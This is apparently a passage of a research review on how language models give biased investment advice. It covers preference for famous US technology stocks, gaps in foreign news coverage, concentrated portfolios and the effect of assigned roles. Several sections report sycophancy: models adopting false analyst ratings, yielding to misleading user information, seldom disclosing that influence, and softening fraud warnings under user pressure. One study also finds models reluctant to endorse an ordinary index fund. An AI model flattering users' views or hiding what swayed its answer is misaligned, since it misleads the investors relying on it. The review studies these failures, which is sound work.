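Entropy is 1 when the two answers are equally likely, about 0.47 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 when the model is certain. A model should have high entropy on balanced evidence, because the arguments cancel out. GPT-4.1 did, but DeepSeek-V3's entropy was very low. When opposing arguments were in the majority, GPT-4.1's entropy fell and DeepSeek-V3's rose sharply, so DeepSeek-V3 became less certain when the evidence clearly favoured one side.

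### Newer models and reasoning

These results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model can add up the percentages in the prompt, so the test would measure its arithmetic rather than its preferences. This is a serious limitation, because most leading chatbots now use reasoning. Reasoning models may still have preferences, though. Real evidence rarely comes with a price change attached to each fact, so a model has to judge how much each fact matters, and a preference could affect that judgement.

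Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, repeated the balanced test on five models with downloadable weights, as part of a study on adjusting a model's leaning from the inside. The average scores varied widely:

| Model | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small | −0.03 |

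The DeepSeek model reasons before it answers, and its low score fits the idea that reasoning models can add up the evidence, but Mistral Small also scored close to zero. Llama 4 Scout scored lower than in any sector of the earlier test, where its scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. The prompts may explain this, since Park and colleagues told the models to choose the direction the evidence leaned. A preference score probably depends on the prompt as well as the model.

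Current chatbots also mostly recommended buying in one study, though it did not test them on balanced evidence. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Excluding "hold" answers, 98% of Claude's recommendations were to buy, as were 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's. When all three models recommended buying or selling the same stock on the same day, they all said "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen.

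Such figures can't show how much of the optimism was built into the models. The stocks were those of well-known companies, and there may have been good reasons to recommend them. Leaving out the "hold" answers also makes the models look more one-sided than they were, because a cautious model could have answered "hold" instead of "sell". Still, a fall in the market made notably little difference to how often the models agreed on buying.

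### The first names that come up

Most people ask a chatbot what to buy without giving it a balanced list of arguments, so the model has to come up with the names itself. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, investment length, risk tolerance, market conditions and product type. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 567,000 queries about stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios.

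The models favoured the same few companies. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by money allocated in all seven models, and Apple was among the top two in six. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple. Microsoft made up 23.3% of GPT-4o's stock recommendations. GPT-4o named an average of 3.54 stocks per answer, so about 83% of its answers included Microsoft. These prompts asked for lists without explanations, so the results don't show how often this leads to portfolios full of famous companies.

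Zhi and colleagues measure the concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 when a few products receive nearly everything. Stocks averaged 0.95, the highest of any asset class. This average is hard to interpret because the index covers only stocks that the model named at least once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks and scored 0.91, while Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 278 and scored 0.94. A model that recommended only Apple and Microsoft, equally often, would score 0, so the shares of money and recommendations are more informative.

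Putting almost a third of the money in Apple goes well beyond what a broad index fund would do. A high share for Apple is not a bias in itself, because such a fund weights companies by their market value and so invests far more in Apple than in a small company.

Zhi and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to think step by step or to treat each group fairly, but these lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average. The fairness instruction lowered it by 0.17 in Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.13 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but raised it by 0.05 in DeepSeek-V3.

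### Does the name alone change the answer?

The simplest way to isolate the effect of a company's name is to show a model the same text with and without it. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) did this with the financial results of companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2019 to 2023. Seven models rated descriptions of company performance from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), using one prompt that named the company and one that did not.

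The following shares come from the paper's counts of about 10,000 pairs of ratings per model:

| Model | Rating rose with the name | Rating fell with the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 4% |

Adding the company's name changed six models' ratings in 12% to 33% of cases, nearly always by a single point. It usually raised GPT-4o's rating but usually lowered Claude 3 Haiku's. The seventh model, Qwen2-7B, gave usable answers too rarely for a fair comparison.

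The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the company's name from random variation between answers. The texts could also reveal the company when the prompt did not name it. The paper's sample text mentions the Nissan Group, so a model might have recognised Nissan anyway, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

The role of company size is less clear in this experiment than in the one by Lee and colleagues. Nakagawa and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 tended to rate smaller companies more negatively when it knew their names, but their own figures suggest the opposite, since the companies whose ratings rose were smaller on average than those whose ratings fell. In the other six models, the companies whose ratings rose were larger on average, though in several the difference was tiny.

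Other findings on company size are also mixed. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* examined about 150 US stocks and found that Qwen models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, rose with a company's size and valuation. But *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) found a correlation of less than 10% between models' scores and companies' market value. The tasks differ, and a model may well be more confident about a large company without scoring its news more favourably.

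### How uneven coverage could create a preference

CFA Institute points out that stocks with more media coverage, analyst attention, trading and online discussion dominate the data models learn from. Zhi and colleagues suggest that this is why models often recommend Apple and Microsoft.

Coverage could affect answers in at least two ways, through its frequency and its tone. If "Apple" often follows phrases such as "stocks to buy" in the training text, the model will give it a high probability when a user asks for stocks to buy. A company that journalists mostly praise will also have more favourable associations than one they mostly criticise. Both effects can occur even if the company is not a good investment at today's price.

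This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on US companies don't test it directly. Apple and Microsoft are large and profitable as well as famous, so a model that favoured profitable companies would produce much the same list as one that favoured famous ones. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare models trained on different amounts of coverage of the same companies.

### American and Chinese models on the same companies

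Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found such a case in China, where local media report on many companies that American media barely mention. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models were trained on data up to about mid-2024. They asked each model to predict the share price and earnings per share on 31 December 2024 without looking anything up, and to write a short description of the business.

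GPT-4.1 was more optimistic on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. This is the reverse of the home bias common among human investors, so Cao and colleagues call it "foreign bias".

GPT-4.1's forecasts were also less accurate than DeepSeek's, with an average error 12.3% larger for prices and 67.8% larger for earnings. The extra error in earnings was 1.8 yuan per share, far more than the 0.40 yuan gap between the average forecasts, so general optimism can explain only a small part of it. DeepSeek's price forecasts were not accurate either. Bohui Zhang (2026), who discussed *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a conference in Singapore, calculated from the reported figures that their average error was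 about 8.8 yuan, or more than 40% of the average forecast.

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to missing information. Over two years, the Chinese media they tracked published about 27 articles on the average company in the sample, while the American media published fewer than two. The Chinese coverage contained more negative than positive articles, and the American coverage was slightly positive. A model trained mostly on English text may therefore have missed much of the bad news.

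To test this, they changed what the models could read and how the researchers asked:

| Version of the test | How much higher the OpenAI model's price forecast was |
|---|---|
| Original test | 2.42 yuan |
| Prompts in Mandarin | 1.52 yuan |
| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | 1.66 yuan |
| Web search switched on | 0.53 yuan |
| Summaries of Chinese news in the prompt | −0.80 yuan (not distinguishable from zero) |

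Adding the Chinese news lowered GPT-4.1's forecasts and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, which is consistent with DeepSeek having already learned much of that information in training. The gap between the two models' forecasts was also about 30% smaller for Chinese companies with a US listing, which American media and analysts cover more closely. For 5,844 US companies, the forecasts did not differ significantly.

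Cao and colleagues also argue that the news was absent from GPT-4.1's training text. They reason that if the model had learned the news weakly, the gap would have narrowed but not disappeared. This inference is less secure, because two years of news summaries in a prompt might completely override a weak association.

They also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no difference between the models. This suggests that a Chinese name alone doesn't make GPT-4.1 optimistic. Zhang is puzzled that both models made forecasts for companies about which no information exists. Their forecasts for real companies might therefore also depend less on specific knowledge than the explanation assumes. Zhang also asks whether the result holds for other American and Chinese models and for other forecast dates.

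Missing coverage can make a model too optimistic or too pessimistic. For a company whose negative news appeared almost only in Chinese media, GPT-4.1's forecast was estimated to be about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. When American media had missed positive news instead, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower. An investor who asks about a little-known foreign company usually can't tell in which direction the answer may be biased, because developers rarely disclose what their training text contains.

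## Do models copy the opinions they are shown?

Language models often move towards an opinion in the prompt, and many do so even when it is false. Hu and Zhao tested this with the 8,868 analyst reports in Fin-Bias. The first sentence of each report gives the analyst's rating, such as "We are maintaining our HOLD rating on Oracle Corp." Nineteen models read each report in three versions: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a false rating. In the false version of the Oracle report, "HOLD" became "SELL" and the rest of the text stayed the same. The prompt told the model to analyse the report logically and give its own rating.

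These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Agreed with the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

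Agreement was high even without the rating, probably because the rest of the report makes the analyst's view fairly clear. A model that disagrees with the analyst may match the false rating in the last column by chance. GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst in 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating, so chance could explain a match in at most that share of reports. It matched the false rating in 33.5%, so the false sentence changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports. The false sentence changed GPT-4.1's answer in more than a third. Gemma 7B matched the false rating no more often than it might have by chance.

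Hu and Zhao report that models agreed with false ratings about 30% of the time on average, but their figures for the nineteen models average 38%. Most of the false ratings were more pessimistic than the real ones, because analysts had rated 72% of the stocks bullish and a false rating for those could only be neutral or bearish. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a falsely low rating can make a model more pessimistic. It provides less evidence on whether a falsely high one can make a model more optimistic.

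### When it is reasonable to follow an analyst

An analyst's rating is also evidence. The analyst may have spoken to managers or built a detailed forecast, so it may be sensible for a model to take the rating into account.

Even weak evidence can change many answers. Suppose that after reading a report, a model gives "bullish" and "neutral" a 50% chance each of being right, and that analysts give a bullish rating 1.5 times as often when "bullish" is right as when "neutral" is. By Bayes' rule, a bullish rating raises the odds of "bullish" from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%. That is a rise of only ten percentage points, but the model should now answer "bullish" in every such case. GPT-5.1's rise in agreement from 87% to 95% could therefore come from sensible use of the evidence, from deference, or from both.

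The false ratings help to distinguish trusting the label from learning about the stock. Hu and Zhao chose them arbitrarily, so the ratings contain no information about the company, and a model that moves towards one is only trusting the label.

Relying on the rating may still have been reasonable, because the model had no information showing that it was false. A "sell" rating above a fairly positive report is odd, but a professional analyst might have had a reason that the report left out. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model became more pessimistic about the company or simply repeated the rating in the document.

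A stricter test would give the model the analyst's past accuracy and check whether its answer shifted by the amount that accuracy justifies. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes related work that compares a model's answers with the Bayesian posterior, the probability the model should reach by applying Bayes' rule to its own beliefs.

### Did the ratings predict returns?

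Analysts' ratings were usually wrong in Hu and Zhao's test, so a model that copied them would usually be wrong too. The ratings matched the stock's later performance 33.1% of the time. Hu and Zhao measured performance by the stock's abnormal return, corrected for beta, over the 60 trading days after the analyst's report. They labelled the top 30% of each year's results bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral.

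This is almost exactly what chance would give. The analysts rated 72.3% of stocks bullish, 27.4% neutral and 0.3% bearish. If those ratings had no connection with returns, the expected accuracy would be:

0.723 × 30% + 0.274 × 40% + 0.003 × 30% = 32.7%

Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. The ratings were therefore very poor predictors of returns over these 60 days, although analysts might do better over a longer period.

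The models did no better. Most were right 32% to 34% of the time when shown the rating. Removing it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 33.0% to 33.6% and had similarly small effects on the other three commercial models. Several small open models fell to about 27% without the rating. Answering "bullish" every time would have scored higher, so the drop is hard to explain by the missing rating alone.

Hu and Zhao then tried to remove the analyst's opinions from the rest of the report. Their program deleted every sentence containing a word that a standard dictionary of opinion words marks as strongly subjective. Compared with removing only the rating, this raised accuracy from 33.6% to 34.2% for GPT-5.1, from 33.9% to 35.9% for GPT-4.1 and from 34.2% to 36.5% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The method is crude, and in the Oracle report it also deleted a plain description of the company's software.

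They also retrained three open models on pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer ignored the analyst and argued for the rating that matched the stock's later return, while the rejected answer followed the analyst's reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 38.2%, the highest in the study.

It is unclear whether these gains come from more independent judgement. "Neutral" was the right answer 40% of the time and "bullish" only 30%, so a model would also improve by becoming less bullish about every stock. Deleting an analyst's enthusiastic sentences could easily have that effect. Even the best result was below the 40% a model could get by always answering "neutral" without reading the reports.

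### Assigned roles, retrieved documents and memory

A prompt can also tell the model what kind of investor to be. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, tested how this changes the analysis of the same company. They used twelve models with downloadable weights and 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that S&P 500 companies filed for 2013 to 2024.

For each report, the model gave a personalised score and an evidence score, both from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). The researchers told it to keep the evidence score independent of the user and of its own role. They assigned it nine roles, including a short seller (who bets on falling prices), a risk manager and a long-only investor (who only buys), and compared each with a neutral analyst.

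The model's assigned role could affect the evidence score in two ways. Software selected up to eight passages from each report, and a search written for a short seller might find more bad news. The model might also interpret the same passages more negatively in that role. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the test with identical passages for every role. They then made the model a neutral analyst again and described the user's outlook in a short profile, as if saved from earlier chats.

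For DeepSeek-V3.1, the short seller's outlook had these effects:

| Where the outlook appeared | Shift in the evidence score |
|---|---|
| In the model's role and the search for passages | 0.23 |
| In the model's role only | 0.20 |
| In the user's profile only | 0.05 |

The choice of passages therefore accounted for only about 0.03 of the shift. Most of the shift came from telling the model it was a short seller. Describing the user as worried about large losses had a much smaller effect.

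The other models showed a broadly similar pattern. The four roles with the strongest effects shifted the evidence score by an average of 0.20, and 69% of that shift remained when every role read the same passages. The average shift ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the short seller's outlook from the role to the user's profile removed 51% to 87% of the remaining effect.

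One of the most extreme cases was a Coca-Cola report from October 2023. The passages mentioned $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but also a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion. Given the same passages, DeepSeek-V3.1 recommended buying the stock as a long-only investor and selling it as a short seller. As a neutral analyst, it recommended holding the stock, whichever of the two outlooks the user's profile described.

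Some of this happened because the model was following conflicting instructions. The short seller's role required it to look for hidden liabilities, while the general instructions required it to keep the evidence score neutral. Asaad and colleagues also have no correct score for comparison, so they can show that the answers changed but not which answer was best. Each profile was a single sentence, whereas a real chatbot's memory may contain far more.

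The profiles had a larger effect for smaller companies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the remaining shift was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. This may be because the model has less information about smaller companies and relies more on the prompt.

### When the user already has a view

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer towards what the user believes. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues measured this in *The Price of Agreement* (2026), using factual questions about company filings. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In others, the prompt included information about the user's preferences or past work that pointed away from the correct answer.

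| Model | Correct normally | Correct after the user proposed a wrong answer | Correct with misleading user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% |

Information about the user lowered accuracy far more than open disagreement did. But accuracy stayed at 80% or above in all four models when the details were harmless, such as a preference for brief answers.

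Some of the "wrong" answers are defensible, however. In one example, the profile said that the user's team uses its own simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay suppliers. A good assistant might well use that formula, though it should say so. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of the user's information in only 26% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) counted how many of a chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, because investment decisions have no correct answer to check against. They gave 1,510 people a set of decisions, including how much to put in a fund rather than a savings account, and asked which way they were leaning. Across all the tasks, 62% of the arguments from chatbots based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 supported the person's leaning. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to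 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

People who talked to the chatbot still moved away from their first leaning on average. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without AI, and the effect was not significantly different for financial tasks. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favoured the person's leaning and the effect almost disappeared.

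Models don't always side with the user. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), six models moved towards their own opinions when users asked for advice, though by very different amounts. The study did not cover investing.

Something similar may happen with stocks, because general optimism can look like agreement. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared AI and human replies to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where people discuss individual stocks. A model estimated the probability that the stock would rise, first from the post alone and then from the post with a reply. The AI replies raised this estimate by an average of 0.03, while human replies lowered it by 0.23.

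The AI replies were also more bullish than the human ones when the original post was bearish, so simple agreement with the post can't explain the gap. Most of the gap exists because the human replies were sceptical, and commenters on this forum may be unusually harsh. Asking the AI to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap by only 14%. The AI replies came from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so current chatbots may behave differently.

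### False claims and fraudulent offers

The greatest danger would be a model that encourages someone already keen on a scam. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested seven models on twelve investments, some of them fraudulent. The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half.

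The models warned enthusiastic users about the frauds about as strongly as neutral ones, with warnings averaging 4.64 and 4.57 respectively on a scale from 0 to 5. No model endorsed a fraud in its first answer, whereas 13% to 14% of people playing the same advisory role did. But the models were more cautious in general, and endorsed legitimate low-risk investments, such as an index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

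Some models gave weaker warnings when the user kept pushing. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.33 points after the user's second message and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much milder warnings than Claude about medium-risk investments, such as a peer-to-peer lending platform, even before any pressure.

Fraud is a relatively easy case, because a promise of 40% a year with no risk is suspicious whoever describes it. A model has much less reason to object to an ordinary stock that the user loves. Powdthavee described each offer in the prompt, so the results don't show how well a chatbot would recognise a false or promotional page found through web search. The false ratings in Fin-Bias suggest that such a page could mislead it, since a single unsupported sentence in a long and otherwise genuine report often changed a model's answer.

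## Which stocks do chatbots tell people to buy?

Chatbots' stock recommendations lean heavily towards large American technology companies whose shares have recently risen and which are often in the news. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for recommendations every day and recorded the answers as they arrived, which rules out look-ahead bias.

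### Daily portfolios from four chatbots

The researchers used two main kinds of prompt. In the first, which they began sending on 22 August 2025, they asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over the next year. In the second, they asked the model to actively manage an existing portfolio, which ChatGPT 5.0 started doing on 23 September. On 2 January 2026 they added a prompt in which they asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1. They tested ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. All four companies have since released newer models.

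The portfolios contained few stocks. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia, whereas an equal split would have put about 5% into each stock. Gemini's portfolios had a median of only 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the AI portfolios on average, and many sectors were missing. According to the researchers, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, a news site for financial advisers, ChatGPT's portfolio became even more concentrated as the model managed it, and the other three chatbots' portfolios seemed to do the same.

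The recommended companies were also far from typical. This is how they compare with the average company in the researchers' full sample:

| | Recommended companies | Average company |
|---|---|---|
| Market value (average company = 1) | 15.3 | 1 |
| News articles per company | 156,800 | 16,500 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The book-to-market ratio is the value of a company's net assets in its accounts divided by its stock market value. At a ratio of 0.24, investors pay a dollar for every 24 cents of net assets, usually because they expect profits to grow quickly. If profits grow less than expected, the price can fall a lot.

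Without a limit on risk, the portfolios had an average beta of 1.6. When the prompt limited beta to between 0.9 and 1.1, the portfolios were consistently near the top of that range.

The portfolios also leaned towards momentum stocks, whereas models in the experiment by Lee and colleagues favoured the argument for buying stocks that had fallen. Those models were comparing two arguments about one company, while here they had to choose the companies themselves. Many people write about a company whose share price has soared, so a model can fill a portfolio with past winners even if it would reject an argument for buying them.

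Some of these features may come from the question. A model can't beat an index by recommending a fund that tracks it, so a request to beat the market pushes the model towards individual stocks, and choosing ones with a high beta is one of the easiest ways to have a chance of beating the index. Carlin and colleagues found in pre-tests that the wording and tone of the request made no difference, but "beat the index" is a different task from "what should I do with my savings?". Baldinger found that an AI assistant moved customers towards index funds on a platform where they could ask about their finances more generally.

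### Ten stocks that fall together

A list of ten or twenty companies can be poorly diversified if they are all in the same industry. Suppose one investor splits $10,000 equally among ten technology stocks, and another splits the same amount equally among one technology stock and nine stocks from unrelated industries, such as food, insurance and railways. If demand for technology collapses and every technology stock falls by 40%, the first investor loses $4,000, while the second loses $400 as long as the other nine stocks hold their value.

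The protection depends on correlation, a measure of how closely two stocks move together. It is 0 when their movements are unrelated and 1 when they move in lockstep. If every stock has the same volatility (the typical size of its yearly swings) and every pair has the same correlation, then for an equal split among n stocks:

Portfolio volatility = stock volatility × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

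With a volatility of 40% for each stock, and made-up but plausible correlations, the formula gives:

| Number of stocks | Same industry (correlation 0.6) | Different industries (correlation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 32% | 21% |
| 100 | 31% | 18% |

Ten stocks from different industries are much safer here than a hundred from one industry. After the first ten technology stocks, adding more hardly reduces the risk, because the remaining risk is that the whole industry falls.

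Unequal weights reduce the protection further. If Nvidia makes up 19% of a portfolio and nineteen other stocks share the rest equally, the portfolio is about as concentrated as one with fourteen equal holdings. (This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.) If Nvidia's share price halved, the investor would lose 9.5% of their money even if the other prices didn't change.

### Media attention or something else?

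Carlin and colleagues conclude that chatbots choose stocks primarily by how much media attention the companies receive, but the averages in their data can't establish this. The recommended companies get about 9.5 times as many news articles as the average company, but they are also worth about 15 times as much. A model that picked the largest companies would produce a large gap in news coverage too. Past returns raise the same problem, because a company whose share price doubles gets more news coverage as a result.

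Regression can separate these influences by estimating how the outcome changes with one variable while the other variables in the equation stay the same. In effect, it compares companies that are similar in size and past returns but differ in news coverage. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin and colleagues used fractional logit, a type of regression suited to outcomes that are proportions, such as a stock's share of a portfolio. Its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. These regressions confirmed that a company's ability to attract attention within corporate news had a major influence on the recommendations.

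The method has difficulty with the largest companies, which matter most. For example, no company that journalists ignore is similar to Nvidia in value and recent performance. The estimate for such companies therefore depends on assumptions about how size and press attention each affect recommendations, and different assumptions could change how much of the effect is attributed to each.

Attention could also be a proxy for something the regression omits. This could be the analyst research, trading and online discussion that CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) lists alongside media coverage, or the fast profit growth that attracted the journalists. The laboratory tests with balanced evidence can't settle this, because they show what a model prefers but not why.

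In Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?*, many AI personas, each playing a different investor, named stocks from memory. A group of 25 personas reproduced 88% of the full crowd's portfolio, and the picks overlapped by 92% with those of a model that had no persona. Quantpedia attributes this to the companies' prominence in the financial media. The overlap shows that the personas added very little, but a model that chose companies by size rather than media prominence would also produce it.

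A direct test of whether publicity affects chatbots' recommendations would follow the same company over time. Suppose a celebrity joined the company's advertising campaign, which has little to do with the company's value. If the publicity made chatbots recommend the stock more often, the company's size and profits could not explain the change.

Users who ask a chatbot for stock picks get a list of famous companies. David Trainer, whose firm New Constructs sells its own AI-based stock research, told Institutional Investor that when a chatbot is asked for the best stocks, it will go with "what's most popular".

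### Did the popular stocks pay off?

The recommended portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% over six months, a statistically significant difference. Adjusting for company size, valuation and past returns reduced the advantage to 0.64%, which Carlin and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Almost two-thirds of the gain therefore came from owning the kinds of stocks that were doing well, which an investor could have done without a chatbot.

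The remaining 0.64% gives investors no good evidence of skill to rely on, though the models may have had some. Stock returns vary so much that a small advantage can take many years to show up clearly, and the researchers had less than one year of data.

Trading costs further weaken the case for active management. In the actively managed portfolios, ChatGPT 5.0 traded 3.13% of the portfolio's value per day and Claude 9.05%. Over 252 trading days, Claude's trades would add up to about 23 times the value of the portfolio. If each trade cost 0.05% of the amount traded, Claude's trading would cost about 1.1% of the portfolio per year and ChatGPT's about 0.4%.

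### Nine investors with $10,000

In *Biased echoes*, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann tested chatbots with an open-ended prompt from a person with $10,000 who wanted to know what to invest in and how much to put into each product. The person was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or a lot of risks, which made nine profiles. In the first of four studies, the researchers sent each profile ten times to each of ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, for 270 prompts in total. They collected the first answers around the middle of 2023, so these models are old.

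They broke down the recommended funds into the companies inside them and compared the portfolios with a Vanguard fund that holds stocks from all over the world. The AI portfolios scored worse on all five kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | Measure | AI portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical | Share of stock investments in US companies | Over 93% | 59% |
| Sector | Concentration in a few sectors | Significantly higher | – |
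| Trend chasing | Share in the three most traded stocks of the previous three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investment | Share in single stocks and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |
| Cost | Yearly fund fees | Significantly higher | 0.07% |

The higher sector concentration came partly from technology, which received over 5% more of the money than in the world fund, and consumer cyclicals, which received over 8% more. Consumer cyclicals are companies, such as carmakers, whose sales depend on how well the economy is doing.

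These measures show how far the portfolios differed from one particular fund, not always how risky they were. The clearest example is trend chasing, which Winder and colleagues measured by how much investors traded a stock rather than how much its price had risen. A high score may therefore only mean that a model recommends popular companies.

The world fund is also a questionable benchmark for cautious investors because it contains only stocks. Copilot put over 46% of the cautious investors' money into government investments, mainly bond funds. Winder and colleagues count this as higher sector concentration, but many advisers would consider it sensible for someone who wants to avoid losses.

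The models adjusted to the investor in some ways. In one comparison, the share in the most traded stocks was 0.67% for people who wanted little risk and 38.18% for those who would accept a lot. About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a financial adviser, although the recommendations sounded fairly confident.

Winder and colleagues then tracked the portfolios from July 2023 to the start of January 2025 and compared their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the risk-free rate by volatility, with the world fund's. For example, a portfolio that beats the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points with 20% volatility has a ratio of 0.5. ChatGPT's and Gemini's ratios did not differ significantly from the fund's. Copilot's was 1.14 lower, and the shortfall was largest for cautious investors.

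Part of Copilot's poor result may come from the method. The researchers treated products without a price history, such as savings accounts, as earning nothing, so a savings account that paid as much as government debt would appear to earn less. Only 7% of the recommended investments lacked a price history, but they were probably more common in cautious portfolios.

The period also suited the other two chatbots' portfolios, since technology stocks did very well in those 18 months. After adjusting for volatility, however, portfolios with extra technology only matched the world fund. Winder and colleagues reasonably expect such portfolios to do worse when the sector falls, but their data do not include a long fall that could test this.

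### Asking for a better portfolio

In the other three studies, Winder and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt and compared ChatGPT's answers with and without it. They chose this method because ordinary investors can change a prompt but can't retrain a model. In the first of these studies, the user refused to pay any management fees. In the second, the user asked ChatGPT to avoid "common investment mistakes", such as poor diversification, cluster risks and active management. In the last, the user wanted to invest responsibly and help global society.

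| | No management fees | Avoid common mistakes | Invest responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share | Lower | Down by over 10 points, to 80% | Lower |
| Sector concentration | Lower | Lower | No significant change |
| Most traded stocks | No reduction | Similar to the world fund | Lower |
| Active investments | Somewhat lower, still over 48% | Down by over 32% | Up by over 29% |
| Fund fees | No significant reduction | Down by more than 0.06 points | Higher |
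| Sharpe ratio compared with the world fund | No significant difference | No significant difference | Significantly lower |

Asking for no fees did not significantly reduce fees. Even the reduction of 0.06 percentage points from the second prompt saves only about $6 a year on $10,000. The shift away from single stocks and active funds probably matters more to the investor.

The prompt that listed common mistakes worked much better. It reduced the share in technology by about 8 percentage points and in consumer cyclicals by about 9, but the US share remained far above the world fund's 59%. The prompt named several of the risks that the researchers later measured, so the result mainly shows that ChatGPT can follow a specific instruction. Investors who don't know about diversification need the most help, but they wouldn't know to write that instruction.

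Better diversification did not improve the Sharpe ratio. Winder and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts can't remove all the weaknesses of the advice. Another explanation is that the study covered a technology boom. Diversification mostly helps when the popular sector falls, so spreading money beyond technology was bound to look unrewarding in that period.

When asked to invest responsibly, ChatGPT moved money into utilities, mostly for green energy, and picked more single stocks and active funds. The portfolios' average score for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance did not rise significantly, but very low scores became less common. The Sharpe ratio was 0.76 below the world fund's over 18 months, which is a short test for a portfolio that depends so much on one sector.

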